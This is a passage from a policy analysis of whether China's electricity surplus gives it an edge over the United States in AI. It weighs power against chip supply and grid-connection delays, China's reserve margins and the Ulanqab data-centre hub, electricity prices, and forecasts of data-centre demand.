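The strong version also has a timing problem. Musk expects China to have good chips around 2029 or 2030. He also told Patel that within three to four years chips, not power, would limit companies like his, because he expects to have moved data centres into orbit by then. On that timetable, China's chips would arrive just as the American power shortage ended. The strong version holds only if the shortage lasts into the 2030s or China's chips come early.

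### What its holders want done

Most people who make the argument want to prove its second premise wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objected that flat electricity output is "a policy choice". Musk largely agrees, and his forecast of Chinese dominance is closer to a warning about what happens if nobody acts. In the January podcast where he made it, he also said that there would not be "some energy crisis" and that batteries charged at night could double the energy America gets from its existing plants (The Singju Post, 2026).

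OpenAI has the longest list of requests. Lehane asked for a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year. To reach it, he wanted:

- faster environmental permits and quicker grid connections, especially for data centres that can cut their use when the grid is strained;
- federal loans for transmission lines, and grants or loans for factories that make transformers and other grid equipment;
- wider tax credits, covering grid equipment, AI servers and AI data centres;
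- a national reserve of copper, aluminium and other materials;
- money to train workers, because OpenAI's own five-year plans would need about 20% of the country's existing workforce in some skilled trades.

The target is nearly double what the United States added in 2024 but less than a fifth of what China added in 2025, so meeting it would leave most of the electron gap open. It might still give American AI companies enough power, which is a more sensible goal than matching a country with a far larger manufacturing sector.

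Musk wants fewer obstacles to permits and lower tariffs on solar equipment. Fortune reports that these tariffs run as high as 3,500% on some imports from Southeast Asia. He has also urged other countries to build power plants and offer the electricity to AI companies. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told Congress in 2025 that America needed energy "in all forms" (Tian and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*).

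Someone who accepts the whole argument has a reason to support the ban on selling China advanced lithography machines, even if they doubt it will work forever. If the lack of these machines is all that keeps China from making chips in bulk, the ban gives the United States time to build power plants.

### Whether the speakers' interests matter

| Speaker | Interest |
|---|---|
| Musk | Builds data centres and rents out computing; makes batteries and plans to make solar cells on a large scale |
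| Huang | Sells AI chips, which customers can use only if they have power; export controls limit sales to China |
| Lehane | Represents OpenAI, which had nearly 7 GW of data centres planned when he wrote and wanted faster permits |
| Nadella | Runs a company that buys chips and builds data centres |
| Ma | Organises trips to China for investors, including one devoted to energy |
| Fishman | Works for a consultancy; no obvious stake in American permits |

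These interests do not refute the argument, because whether turbines are sold out does not depend on who complains about it. People with a stake also tend to know things that outsiders don't. Nadella, for example, is better placed than any analyst to say how many chips Microsoft cannot use. Some have also spent heavily because they believe the argument. After trouble with permits in Tennessee, xAI built a power plant across the border in Mississippi to supply Colossus 2.

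A claim that rests on the speaker's word calls for caution when the speaker stands to gain from it. *马斯克预警AI行业电力缺口* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that Musk told the G20 that Google and Anthropic rent computing from his company SpaceX because it built its own generators. That may be true, but it also promotes SpaceX, and the customers may have had other reasons, such as price or the number of chips on offer. Lehane's choice to cite capacity rather than energy calls for similar caution. His figures may be accurate, but they also make the strongest case for the permits and tax credits his company wants.

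## The case that chips or speed of connection matter more

Many people who reject the case for China accept its figures on electricity. Some think that chips, not power, limit how much AI computing a country can do. Others agree with Musk that American data centres are short of power but think national electricity output has little to do with the shortage. They think the important figure is time to power, the time from the start of a data centre project to the delivery of its electricity.

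### Chips as China's limit

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire concedes that China equals or surpasses the United States in power generation, as well as in data, research talent, algorithms and applications. He argues that the American lead rests on computing power alone, and he expects that lead to grow. He calculates that even if Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes twice as many as the highest public estimates suggest, its output would amount to about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027.

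McGuire also points out that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, a ratio Goldman Sachs expects to reach nine by 2027. He attributes this mainly to Chinese companies being unable to get enough chips to fill the buildings. Lower revenue could also explain some of the gap. But DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese AI developers, has said repeatedly that access to compute is its biggest constraint, and the people Rui Ma met on her tour regarded power as a solved problem.

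China could easily power the AI chips it cannot make for itself. On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200, a close relative of the H100, to China. McGuire estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If each needs the same 1.5 kW of site power as the H100s in xAI's Memphis data centre, three million would draw 4.5 GW. Running all year, they would use 39 TWh, less than 0.4% of what China generated in 2025.

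The success of Chinese models is a possible objection. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that they would match American ones that year, despite the shortage of chips. RAND answers that a country can match its rival's best model and still have far less capacity to run such models across its economy.

### Chips as America's limit

It is harder to show that chips are also the limit in the United States. *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?*, by four Epoch AI researchers, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. It appeared in December 2025 in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter whose articles give their authors' opinions and not necessarily the organisation's.

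The economic argument is that electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, so AI companies can outbid most other customers and use power sources those customers couldn't afford. AI also uses only a few percent of American electricity so far, according to Epoch AI, compared with 12% for air conditioning, though data centres' power needs have been roughly doubling every year.

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers a national project that pools America's computing resources. By the end of 2027, such a project could carry out a training run that companies would otherwise reach around 2030, and chips would limit it more than power would. But it would have government support that a private developer waiting for a substation lacks.

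The argument from cost has a similar weakness. Companies would pay a high price for power, but that doesn't mean anyone can deliver it by the date they want. If gas turbine makers have no free production slots until 2030, a buyer who bids more mostly gets turbines sooner by making another buyer wait longer.

### Time to power as the limit

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025) takes the opposite view of the American problem, calling electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, published the paper, and OpenAI paid for the work. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, developers face waits of up to seven years for power.

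CSIS and McGuire disagree about whether chips or electricity are in short supply. McGuire writes that Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand, while CSIS writes that the largest cloud companies cannot get enough electricity for the chips they already have. Nadella's remark about chips he could not plug in supports CSIS, at least for Microsoft. But CSIS gives no count of idle chips, and a company can have more chips than it can power at one site while it waits for deliveries at another.

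Both sides can also cite xAI's Memphis data centre. CSIS uses it to show that developers value speed above price, because xAI rented gas generators on trailers that cost far more to run than a large power plant. It is equally good evidence that a rich company can pay for other sources of power when the grid is slow to connect it.

CSIS blames the shortage on a decline in the capacity that planners can rely on. America's total capacity grew by 172 GW after 2010, to 1,318 GW, but much of the new capacity is wind and solar. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, estimates that 95% of nuclear capacity will be available when demand is highest, compared with 84% of coal, 78% of gas, 34% of onshore wind and 13% of solar. By that measure, it takes about 6.5 GW of solar to replace 1 GW of coal. CSIS applied these percentages to the whole country, which it admits is a rough method, and found that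 dependable capacity had stagnated and might have fallen. It concludes that every new gigawatt of data centre demand needs a new gigawatt of dependable capacity in the same region.

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) also blames slow connections but denies there is an energy shortage. In Texas, 42% of generating capacity went unused for half of 2024. The magazine is describing most hours of the year, when the grid has plenty of spare capacity, while CSIS is describing the peak, when it has very little. A data centre that runs around the clock needs power at the peak too, so CSIS's measure is the right one for it unless it agrees to draw less then.

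Location also matters, not just how soon a data centre can get power. CSIS expects Northern Virginia to reach 20 GW or more of data centres by 2030 despite the waits for power, because companies want its fibre-optic links and fast connections to users. Data centres that only train models have more choice of location, and many are going to states where power comes sooner.

### What a year's delay costs

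Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimated the price of waiting. Their report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace uses a financial model of an imaginary 100 MW data centre, which they placed in each of ten countries. For the American version, the calculation goes as follows:

1. *Building.* They take the cost of the chips, buildings and electrical equipment from Epoch AI and adjust construction costs for each country. The computing equipment is about 70% of the total and costs much the same everywhere.
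2. *Opening date.* In one scenario the site starts on its own gas generators after 18 months. In the other it waits 30 months for the grid. They average the results, which gives 24 months, and allow another year to reach full capacity.
3. *Revenue.* Each GB200 chip earns $10 an hour and is in use 70% of the time, so the site takes in nearly $200 million a month at first. The price falls as better chips appear, and the owner replaces the chips every four years.
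4. *Yearly cash flow.* They subtract spending on equipment, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes over a working life of twelve years.
5. *Present value.* They discount future money by 6% a year after inflation, then add a value for the business at the end of the twelve years, equal to eight times its average yearly operating earnings. The total is about $10 billion.

They then change one input at a time and record how much value the site loses.

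| Change to the American data centre | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |
| Electricity price rises by 25% | $110 million |

The cost of delay comes almost entirely from the discount rate. If the whole $10 billion project starts a year late, its value today is $10 billion divided by 1.06, or $9.43 billion. That is a loss of about $570 million, close to the model's figure. (The model works in whole years, which makes its results for delays slightly uneven.)

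The loss from delay therefore rises and falls with the value of the project, while the loss from expensive electricity hardly depends on it. If the project were worth only $8 billion, a year's delay and a doubled electricity price would cost about the same. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that a 5% change in revenue changes the value by about 8.5%, so revenue would only have to be about 12% lower than they assume for the value to fall that far. It could be that much lower, because the rental price of chips is one of their least certain inputs and large customers often get discounts. Their claim that time "swamps every other factor" is too strong. Their conclusion is safer for ordinary differences in electricity prices, since a three-month delay costs more than a 25% rise.

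For some companies the model understates the damage. It assumes that the owner of a late site also buys the chips later, but a company whose chips have already arrived has spent most of the money, and the chips lose value in storage. The model also counts only rent for computing, so it leaves out any advantage from training a better AI model before a competitor does. It starts counting time when a project has its main permits, which excludes the search for a site and the early planning.

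The opening dates are partly a matter of judgement. The American dates are based on 20 projects, which took an average of 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these averages to 18 and 30 months because queues have grown and the sample may favour fast projects. For the Indian grid, they relied mainly on two data centres.

The model's most important limitations for the comparison with China are that its ten countries do not include China and that it treats chips as always available. It can show why an American company would pay to open a data centre sooner, but not whether China connects data centres faster or whether chips are scarcer than power.

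### Why American connections are slow

A new data centre has to apply for a grid connection, and so does any new power plant that will help supply it. They wait in separate queues with similar rules. The best figures are for power plants, whose median wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress.

The grid operator first simulates the hours of highest demand to see whether the new project would overload any lines or transformers. It then estimates the cost of the upgrades, and the developer decides whether to continue. A further study plans the physical connection and adds another cost estimate. If the developer accepts that too, they sign an agreement with the utility, which then starts building. For agreements signed in 2023, the median time from application to signature was 34 months, not including construction.

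Joining the queue costs little, and operators take applicants in order of arrival. Developers therefore apply early, often in several places for the same project, and withdraw when they learn what connecting will cost. They have withdrawn 72% of requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can invalidate the studies of projects later in the queue, because the operator had assumed the abandoned project's upgrades would be built. One wind farm was already running when a new study raised its share of upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million. Most operators now study projects in groups, which makes a single withdrawal less disruptive, but the backlog has continued to grow.

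In October 2025, data centre developers were asking the Texas grid for 143.5 GW, although the grid's record demand from all customers was 85.9 GW. People in the industry told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of such requests are withdrawn when developers have to pay. The queue of requests is therefore a poor measure of how much power AI companies lack, although developers who do intend to build still have to wait.

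Permits are a separate cause of delay, and how long they take varies greatly by state. In January 2025, Texas took 11 days to approve ten gas turbines for Stargate Abilene. Power lines that cross state borders are harder to get approved. PJM has approved several to bring more electricity to Northern Virginia, but CSIS reports that many are stuck because the states on the route must also agree. One of them, the Piedmont Reliability Project, faces political opposition in Maryland.

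States also have to settle who pays. They can easily charge one data centre for its own power plant, but a high-voltage line serves many customers, and utilities normally recover its cost from everyone's bills. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* warns that, without coordination, the rush to build data centres could shift costs to ordinary consumers. But Webster and Willey (2026) found in *Powering AI* that inflation-adjusted prices had generally fallen, or risen less, in states where demand grew quickly. They argue that large new customers can lower average prices if those who benefit from upgrades pay for them.

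Even an approved project may have to wait for equipment. Before the pandemic, large transformers took one year to arrive in North America. They now take more than two years on average, and sometimes five. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from DRI, a research institute at New York University, reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of American data centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delay or cancellation, and attributes this to a shortage of electrical hardware. If that is right, a faster queue would not have prevented most of these delays and cancellations.

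### How approval differs in China

In China, the state decides much of this before a developer applies. *The Real AI Bottleneck*, by rokosbas, describes a programme called East Data, West Computing, begun in 2022, under which four central agencies direct new data centres towards the western provinces. The state-owned grid companies build ahead of demand, so they don't need to wait for a private developer to agree to pay before they start.

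Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, a personal blog post, notes that few independent bodies in China can hold up a project the government favours. Useless projects are also hard to stop, so some of the data centres China builds never fill. American reviews and charges slow down good projects, but they also discourage some bad ones.

How much time this saves is uncertain. Jensen Huang has said that an American AI data centre takes about three years from breaking ground, while the Chinese can build a hospital in a weekend. The hospital remark is a joke, and his three-year figure is longer than the two years that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate. The claim that connection is quick in China still rests mainly on the accounts of people who know its power industry, such as David Fishman, rather than on a comparison of similar projects.

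### Where the two views part

McGuire's best evidence is about China and CSIS's is about the United States, so both could be right, with China short of chips and the United States short of connections. The United States would still be well ahead for now. On McGuire's figures for 2025, Nvidia made about 20 times as much computing power as Huawei, so even if half of Nvidia's chips went unused, the rest would provide about ten times as much. This ratio is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries, because Nvidia sells to many others and China already has foreign chips.

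The views conflict mainly over what limits American companies and how far money can solve the problem.

| Question | Chips first | Time to power | Evidence against chips first | Evidence against time to power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What limits American computing? | The supply of chips | The wait for power | Several large companies store chips for months because they lack power | Data centres with power stand empty because chips are late |
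| Can money shorten the wait? | Yes, because power is a small part of the cost | Only partly, because permits and equipment take time | Companies that offer several times the usual price still wait years | Waits shorten as companies pay more, without new rules |
| What would help China most? | More advanced chips | Faster connections than its rivals | China gets millions of advanced chips and its computing hardly grows | China connects sites much faster but still falls behind for lack of chips |
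| What should the American government do first? | Keep China from getting advanced chips | Speed up permits and grid connections | China catches up in computing with the controls in place | Connections speed up but American computing grows no faster |

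## Whether China has spare electricity where AI needs it

The capacity that China can rely on at peak demand exceeds that demand by much less than the usual reserve margin figure suggests. David Fishman's statement that the margin has never fallen below 80% to 100% is the usual evidence that a data centre in a particular province can get power on a hot evening. A margin that large makes sense only if it counts wind and solar farms as if they always ran at full power. China's lead in total generation doesn't show that the data centre can get power at that time either.

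### The size of the reserve margin

At the end of 2025 China had 3,890 GW of generating capacity, according to Xinhua (2026). Wind and solar farms made up 47.3% of that capacity but produced only 22% of the year's electricity, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). Mysteel's *NDRC* (2026) reported that demand in the summer of 2026 peaked at 1,557 GW, about 50 GW above the previous year's record. The margin at that peak would be 150%, more than Fishman claimed, only if every plant could run at full power.

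The table recalculates the margin using the share of wind and solar capacity that the American grid operator PJM assumes will be available at peak demand. For other plants it uses 80%, which is close to PJM's figures for coal and gas. The last line lowers that 80% to 70% to allow for a dry year, when dams hold little water.

| What counts as capacity | GW | Margin over a 1,557 GW peak |
|---|---|---|
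| Every plant at full power | 3,890 | 150% |
| Every plant except wind and solar | 2,050 | 32% |
| Wind at 34%, solar at 13%, other plants at 80% | 2,010 | 29% |
| Wind at 34%, solar at 13%, other plants at 70% | 1,810 | 16% |

PJM's percentages apply only roughly to China. Renewables do help at the peak there, supplying more than 600 GW when demand reached 1,518 GW on 10 July 2026, according to Exame's *Calor e crescimento industrial levam demanda de energia da China* (2026). But solar output fades in the evening while many air conditioners keep running, and cooling accounts for about 30% of national demand.

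Fishman compared his figure with an American margin of 15%, which discounts wind and solar. His method would give the United States a large margin too, about 73%, based on roughly 1,318 GW of capacity and record peak demand of roughly 760 GW.

Two pieces of history also count against his claim. In *A Regional Analysis of Excess Capacity in China's Power Systems*, Lin, Kahrl and Liu put the average margin across China's regional grids at about 28% in 2014, which they considered excessive. Then, from 2020 to 2022, China had its first large blackouts in more than a decade, according to Xu and Wong's *The AI boom needs electricity, but Western grids are strained*. Coal was scarce and expensive in 2021, and drought cut Sichuan's hydropower in 2022. The plants existed but lacked fuel or water. Supply has been stable since, partly because the government responded with a wave of construction.

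Chinese planners are trying to widen the country's supply margin, which they would have little reason to do if it had twice the capacity it needs. The official power-system plan for 2026 to 2030, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划*, puts the "adequacy" of national supply below 1.1 in 2025 and requires it to exceed 1.1 by 2030. This is the only binding target among the plan's 16 indicators. The plan doesn't define adequacy, but if it means dependable supply divided by peak demand, the margin in 2025 was under 10%. The China Electricity Council expected supply and demand to balance nationally in 2026, with possible shortages in some regions at the summer peak (Mo and Li, 2026, *China's power load hits record high, may top 1.6 billion kilowatts*).

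### Spare energy outside the peak

For most of the year China has far more spare capacity. Its 3,890 GW of plants would have generated about 34,100 TWh at full power all year, but they generated 10,580 TWh, an average utilisation of 31%. The same calculation gives 39% for the United States, which generated 4,520 TWh from 1,318 GW. China's official figure is 3,119 hours of full output per plant, or 36%, but it excludes the smallest plants, such as rooftop solar. The 31% is a little low because many plants opened partway through the year.

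Unlike wind and solar farms, China's other power plants can produce more on demand. These plants total 2,050 GW and ran at about 46% of full output. Raising that to 50% would produce another 730 TWh a year, more than the 630 TWh by which Chinese officials expect data centres' demand to grow by 2030. Fishman is therefore right that China could draw on idle coal plants. Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, estimated in Global Times' *China's power use rises 5.3% in H1, showing strong economic activity* (2026) that coal plants had about 20% of their capacity to spare.

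Data centres have to cut back in the worst hours to use this energy without adding to the peak, and some Chinese ones already do. *高温大考下的城市“隐形电厂* (Kang, 2026) describes how data centres postponed non-urgent computing on 14 July 2026 while office buildings raised their thermostats by a degree.

### Goldman Sachs's 400 GW

In November 2025 Goldman Sachs forecast that China would have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, more than three times the 120 GW it expected the world's data centres to need. This figure is more careful than Fishman's because it measures "effective" capacity. Wallstreetcn's *Electricity changes the AI competition landscape!* (2025) reports that 400 GW would be 25% of Chinese peak demand. The American margin of spare capacity had fallen from 26% to 19% in five years, and Goldman thought it might drop below 15%, the level the industry regards as critical. *Goldman Sees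 China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (Murtaugh, 2025) reports that eight of the 13 American regional grids were already at or below critical levels.

If 400 GW of spare capacity is 25% of peak demand, Goldman assumed a peak of about 1,600 GW in 2030. Demand came within 43 GW of that in 2026. If the peak keeps rising by 50 GW a year, as it did that year, it will reach about 1,760 GW in 2030. The forecast's 2,000 GW of effective capacity would leave 240 GW to spare, or 14% of the peak. Officials had expected the peak to rise by 70 to 90 GW in 2026. If it rises that fast in each of the next four years, only about 120 GW would be left. China would probably build more plants if demand grew that fast, but Goldman's forecast doesn't include them.

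Data centres also could not use all of the spare capacity, because a grid needs a reserve for breakdowns and heatwaves. A reserve of 15% of a 1,600 GW peak would take 240 GW of the 400 GW and leave 160 GW, which is still more than Goldman's estimate for the world's data centres. If the peak were 1,760 GW and no plants were added, the reserve would use up all the spare capacity. Goldman's forecast supports the view that China will have a more comfortable margin than the United States, but not that 400 GW will be available for AI.

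### Power in the west, users in the east

National totals also don't show how far electricity has to travel. Most of the wind and solar potential lies in Xinjiang, Gansu, Qinghai and Inner Mongolia, and much of the coal is in the north too. CKGSB, a Beijing business school, points out that the largest users are coastal provinces and cities thousands of kilometres away, such as Guangdong, Jiangsu and Shanghai. Shanghai generated only 52.2% of the electricity it used in 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025 年度）* (2026). Demand in the city peaked at 42 GW, while its own plants never delivered more than 24 GW.

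China moves power east on ultra-high-voltage lines, most of which carry direct current at 800 kilovolts. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to carry the same power, which cuts losses in the wire to a quarter. A typical line carries 8 GW, enough for several of the largest AI sites. The 2,260 km line from Hami in Xinjiang to Chongqing took less than two years to build, from August 2023 to June 2025. Global Times reports that by July 2026 China had 43 ultra-high-voltage lines in service and could move more than 380 GW between regions.

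Under the official plan, west-to-east transmission capacity will grow by about 24% by 2030, from 340 GW to more than 420 GW, while generating capacity will grow by 39%. Unless factories and data centres move towards the new plants, more of the output will go to waste.

Curtailment, which means discarding wind or solar output that the grid can't use or carry, was already rising. The solar rate reached 6.6% in the first half of 2025, up from 3.9% a year earlier, according to Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*. In Tibet it was as high as 34%. The plan aims to use about 90% of wind and solar output nationally and lets the worst-placed regions fall to 85%. At 2025 production levels, curtailing 10% would waste about 260 TWh a year, 1.5 times what Chinese data centres used. But that surplus comes in bursts, around midday or on windy nights, so a data centre that runs constantly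 needs batteries or another power plant for the remaining hours.

Even near a power plant, connecting a data centre to the grid can be slow. Caixin's *China’s AI Boom Puts New Strains on the Grid, Experts Say* (2026) reports that data centres take eight months to build, while substations take three to five years. It also warns that power demand from a cluster of gigawatt-scale sites could swing by more than 100 MW within milliseconds. The article gives no count of delayed projects, so it is only thin evidence against Fishman's view that connection is no problem in China.

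### East Data, West Computing

The government launched its East Data, West Computing programme in February 2022 on the idea that moving data is, in principle, cheaper than moving electricity. The programme began with eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Despite the name, three of the hubs are in the east, around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. The others are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu, Guizhou and the Chengdu–Chongqing area. By June 2024 the hubs had attracted 43.5 billion yuan of direct investment, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025).

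Many of the early centres found few customers. Hanso cites a Beijing industry association, which found that the clusters in Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei used only 34% to 41% of their racks, often for storage instead of computing. A private data line of one gigabit per second cost about 160,000 yuan a month, which for some tasks was 75% of the total cost. Data from Qingyang travelled west to Lanzhou before turning back towards the coast. Some centres had ordinary processors when customers needed GPUs. Local officials had also built centres to get subsidies, and Zhongwei now pays developers only after they have found clients and installed equipment.

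Low use extended beyond western China. The country as a whole used only 36.8% of its AI computing capacity in 2025, according to official research quoted in Xataka's *Donde antes había vacas y patatas, hoy hay centros de datos*. China can have idle capacity and still be short of advanced chips, because a developer who wants thousands of fast, well-connected GPUs gains little from scattered older ones.

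AI training suits the programme better than earlier web services did, because a few milliseconds of delay don't matter for training. Wang Zhaoyang, who runs Alibaba's data centres, says in The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape* that the industry is moving west for training and building in the east for work that needs quick answers.

The government's motive has also changed. Damien Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, notes that the energy plan for 2026 to 2030 treats computing as a way to use surplus wind and solar power. It promotes "green direct connection", in which a wind or solar farm supplies a data centre through its own line. The largest data-centre clusters are in the regions with the most curtailment, so the policy helps AI companies only if they want to locate there.

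### Ulanqab

The programme works best in Ulanqab, a potato-growing city in Inner Mongolia about 350 km from Beijing. Olcott and Wu, in *الصين تسابق الزمن لبناء المزيد من مراكز البيانات*, count 89 data centres built or planned there. An executive in the area told them that companies had committed to about 15 GW. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* reports 109 signed projects by October 2026.

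Fishman told Olcott and Wu that Inner Mongolia might have the largest local electricity surplus in the world. In June, the region had 117 GW of wind capacity and about 130 GW of fossil-fuel capacity, mostly coal. Western Inner Mongolia has its own grid company, and the authorities have let some projects connect power plants directly to data centres, which avoids transmission fees. The average temperature is 4.3°C, so cooling takes little power. Signals reach Beijing and return in about four milliseconds.

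Many of the data centres should take 12 to 18 months to build, only modestly faster than the 18 to 24 months in the United States. The advantage may be greater for large sites that would otherwise wait years for a grid connection. One operator, Centrin Data, opened a centre 16 months after breaking ground, according to Mint's *China's AI power play*. Goldman Sachs puts building costs about 20% below those in large Chinese cities.

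Most of the promised 15 GW is not yet in use. Global Times' *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* reports that computing in Ulanqab used 4.3 TWh in 2025, which is an average draw of about 0.5 GW. At full power all year, 15 GW would use 131 TWh, thirty times as much. Computing in the city has since grown quickly. According to local authorities cited in Global Times' *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging*, the city's main development zone had built 720,000 server racks and was running 460,000 of them. That is 64%, well above the rates in the three struggling clusters.

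It is unclear whether the region would have enough power for all 15 GW. Its fossil-fuel plants alone have almost nine times that capacity, but they already supply local industry and send electricity to other provinces. The surplus also doesn't extend across the whole region. In July 2026 the separate grid in eastern Inner Mongolia broke its demand record five times, and its operator had prepared to ration power as a last resort, according to People's Daily (2026). Water may run short before electricity does. Ulanqab is prone to drought, and when President Xi Jinping visited in October he called for closer coordination of computing, electricity and water.

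### What data centres pay for power

Data centres in Ulanqab pay about 0.358 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with more than 0.60 yuan in many Chinese cities and about 0.80 in Beijing. A site with 1 GW of computing equipment that used 7.1 TWh a year, as in Epoch AI's model, would save about $470 million a year by choosing Ulanqab over Beijing. That is a strong reason to move within China, but it is weak evidence of a Chinese advantage over the United States.

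Claims about that price advantage range from "30% cheaper" to "less than half" because they compare different customers. Mint compares 3 US cents, the lowest price that China's National Energy Administration reports for long contracts, with the 7 to 9 cents that data centres typically pay in Northern Virginia. The table compares other Chinese prices with the same American range.

| Chinese price | US cents per kWh | Compared with Northern Virginia |
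|---|---|---|
| Lowest long-term contracts | 3 | 57% to 67% cheaper |
| Ulanqab | 5.3 | 24% to 41% cheaper |
| Many large cities | over 8.9 | Similar or dearer |
| Beijing | about 11.9 | 32% to 70% dearer |

Three cents is a third of the top Virginian price, whereas Ulanqab's tariff is about a third below the 8.34 cents in Epoch AI's American model. The 30% figure, which Reuters takes from Bank of America, is the fairest of these for national prices because it compares average industrial bills in China and the United States. For a new AI site, it would be better to compare Ulanqab with a windy part of the United States where electricity is cheap. That gap would probably be smaller than the one between Ulanqab and Virginia.

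Subsidies lower the bills further. Mint reports that some data centres pay only half of their electricity bills and the government covers the rest. Half of Ulanqab's tariff would be 2.7 cents. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* reports that data centres that use Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's can also get lower taxes and cheaper electricity and water. These discounts help offset the higher power consumption of Chinese chips. The subsidies shift part of the cost from companies to the public without reducing what it costs the country to generate the electricity.

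### How much Chinese data centres will need

Forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of three.

| Source | Demand in 2030 (TWh) | Share of national use |
|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF | about 250 | 2% |
| Rystad Energy | 289 | 2.3% |
| Bernstein | about 400 | 3% |
| Forecast cited by Reuters | 479 | about 3.5% |
| China Securities | 420 to 670 | 3% to 5% |
| National Energy Administration | 800 | 6% |

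Rystad's figure, from *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues), counts only projects that companies have already announced, so it is closer to a minimum. The China Securities range starts from the official 170 TWh for 2025 and adds 50 to 100 TWh a year for AI, an estimate by the firm's analyst Gao Xing, quoted by Global Neighbours. Gao called this increase about 1% of the national load and thought fears of shortages were overblown, but it recurs every year and would total 250 to 500 TWh after five years.

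To reach 800 TWh, demand would have to grow by 36% a year. Electricity use by internet data services has recently grown faster than that, rising 44% from a year earlier to 49.4 TWh in the first half of 2026 (Qi, 2026, *Record electricity demand in China reflects strong economic momentum*). But that category is narrower than the official total, and one boom year doesn't reliably predict growth over the next four.

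The number of planned sites suggests less demand than the official projection. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm quoted by Olcott and Wu, counts 24 GW of data centre capacity operating in China and another 50 GW under construction or announced, compared with 56 GW operating in the United States. Running at full power all year, China's 74 GW would use about 650 TWh. Reaching the official projection would therefore require many sites that no one has announced, as well as the chips to fill them. Between 300 and 600 TWh looks more likely.

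Even if data centres used 800 TWh a year, they would draw 91 GW on average, about 5% of a 1,760 GW national peak. China could supply that nationally if it keeps building power plants at roughly its present rate. The difficulty would be local, in places where data centres open faster than substations or compete with air conditioners for capacity on the same power lines.

### What coal means for steady supply and emissions

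Coal plants can run on windless nights, when data centres can't rely on wind or solar power. They also make up most of the idle capacity that China could use at short notice. The official plan keeps them as backup and projects that by 2030 non-fossil sources will generate half of China's electricity but provide only about 40% of its dependable supply. The surplus of reliable power that China could use for AI is therefore largely coal power, even though most of the country's new capacity is wind and solar.

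The government wants new data centres in the main hubs to use at least 80% green electricity. A company can meet such a target over a year by buying wind and solar power, even if its servers run on coal power at night. Centrin Data's centre in Ulanqab has its own 16 km power line from wind and solar plants, but it relies on the public grid to run around the clock.

The effect on emissions depends on how the grid would have changed without the data centres. In 2025 new renewable output covered all the growth in Chinese demand, and coal generation fell. If renewable construction continues at the same pace with or without AI, the extra demand will mainly slow the decline of coal. A coal plant emits roughly 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so meeting half of the 630 TWh increase in the official projection with coal would add about 280 million tonnes a year. At the low end of the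 forecasts, an increase of about 120 TWh, meeting half with coal would add about 54 million tonnes.

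## Whether the United States can power the chips it buys

American companies will probably find power for most of the AI chips they buy, but much of it will come late, and some will come from improvised plants whose electricity costs more than grid power. The size of the shortage will depend on how many chips arrive and how well developers can bypass the queue for grid connections.

### How much electricity the chips would need

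American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, according to Smith and colleagues. They forecast 649 TWh for 2030, which would be 11.8% of the national total expected by NERC, the body that monitors the reliability of the North American grid. They start with the servers that manufacturers have shipped or expect to ship, assume that each AI server runs for five years, and multiply the number in use by average power and cooling needs. If companies install 15% fewer AI chips, the 2030 figure falls to 578 TWh. The forecast ranges from 521 to 843 TWh when every uncertain assumption is set to its lowest or highest value.

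The weakest input is the chip forecast. Smith and colleagues compared forecasts from the market research firm IDC and found that recent ones had cut expected shipments for 2030 by as much as half. Expected revenue rose over the same period because manufacturers are selling fewer but larger and more expensive chips. Smith and colleagues also treat all custom AI chips designed by companies such as Google as running in the United States, although some are abroad.

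Other forecasters use different chip numbers and get different results. In early 2025, the IEA used a similar method but forecast about 430 TWh for 2030. EPRI gives a range of roughly 380 to 790 TWh.

Forecasts of total American electricity demand differ even more. NERC's figures imply growth of about 1,380 TWh between 2024 and 2030, while the IEA's imply about 550 TWh. If the IEA is right about the total and Smith and colleagues are right about data centres, data centres would account for more than four-fifths of the growth, whereas the IEA expects them to account for half.

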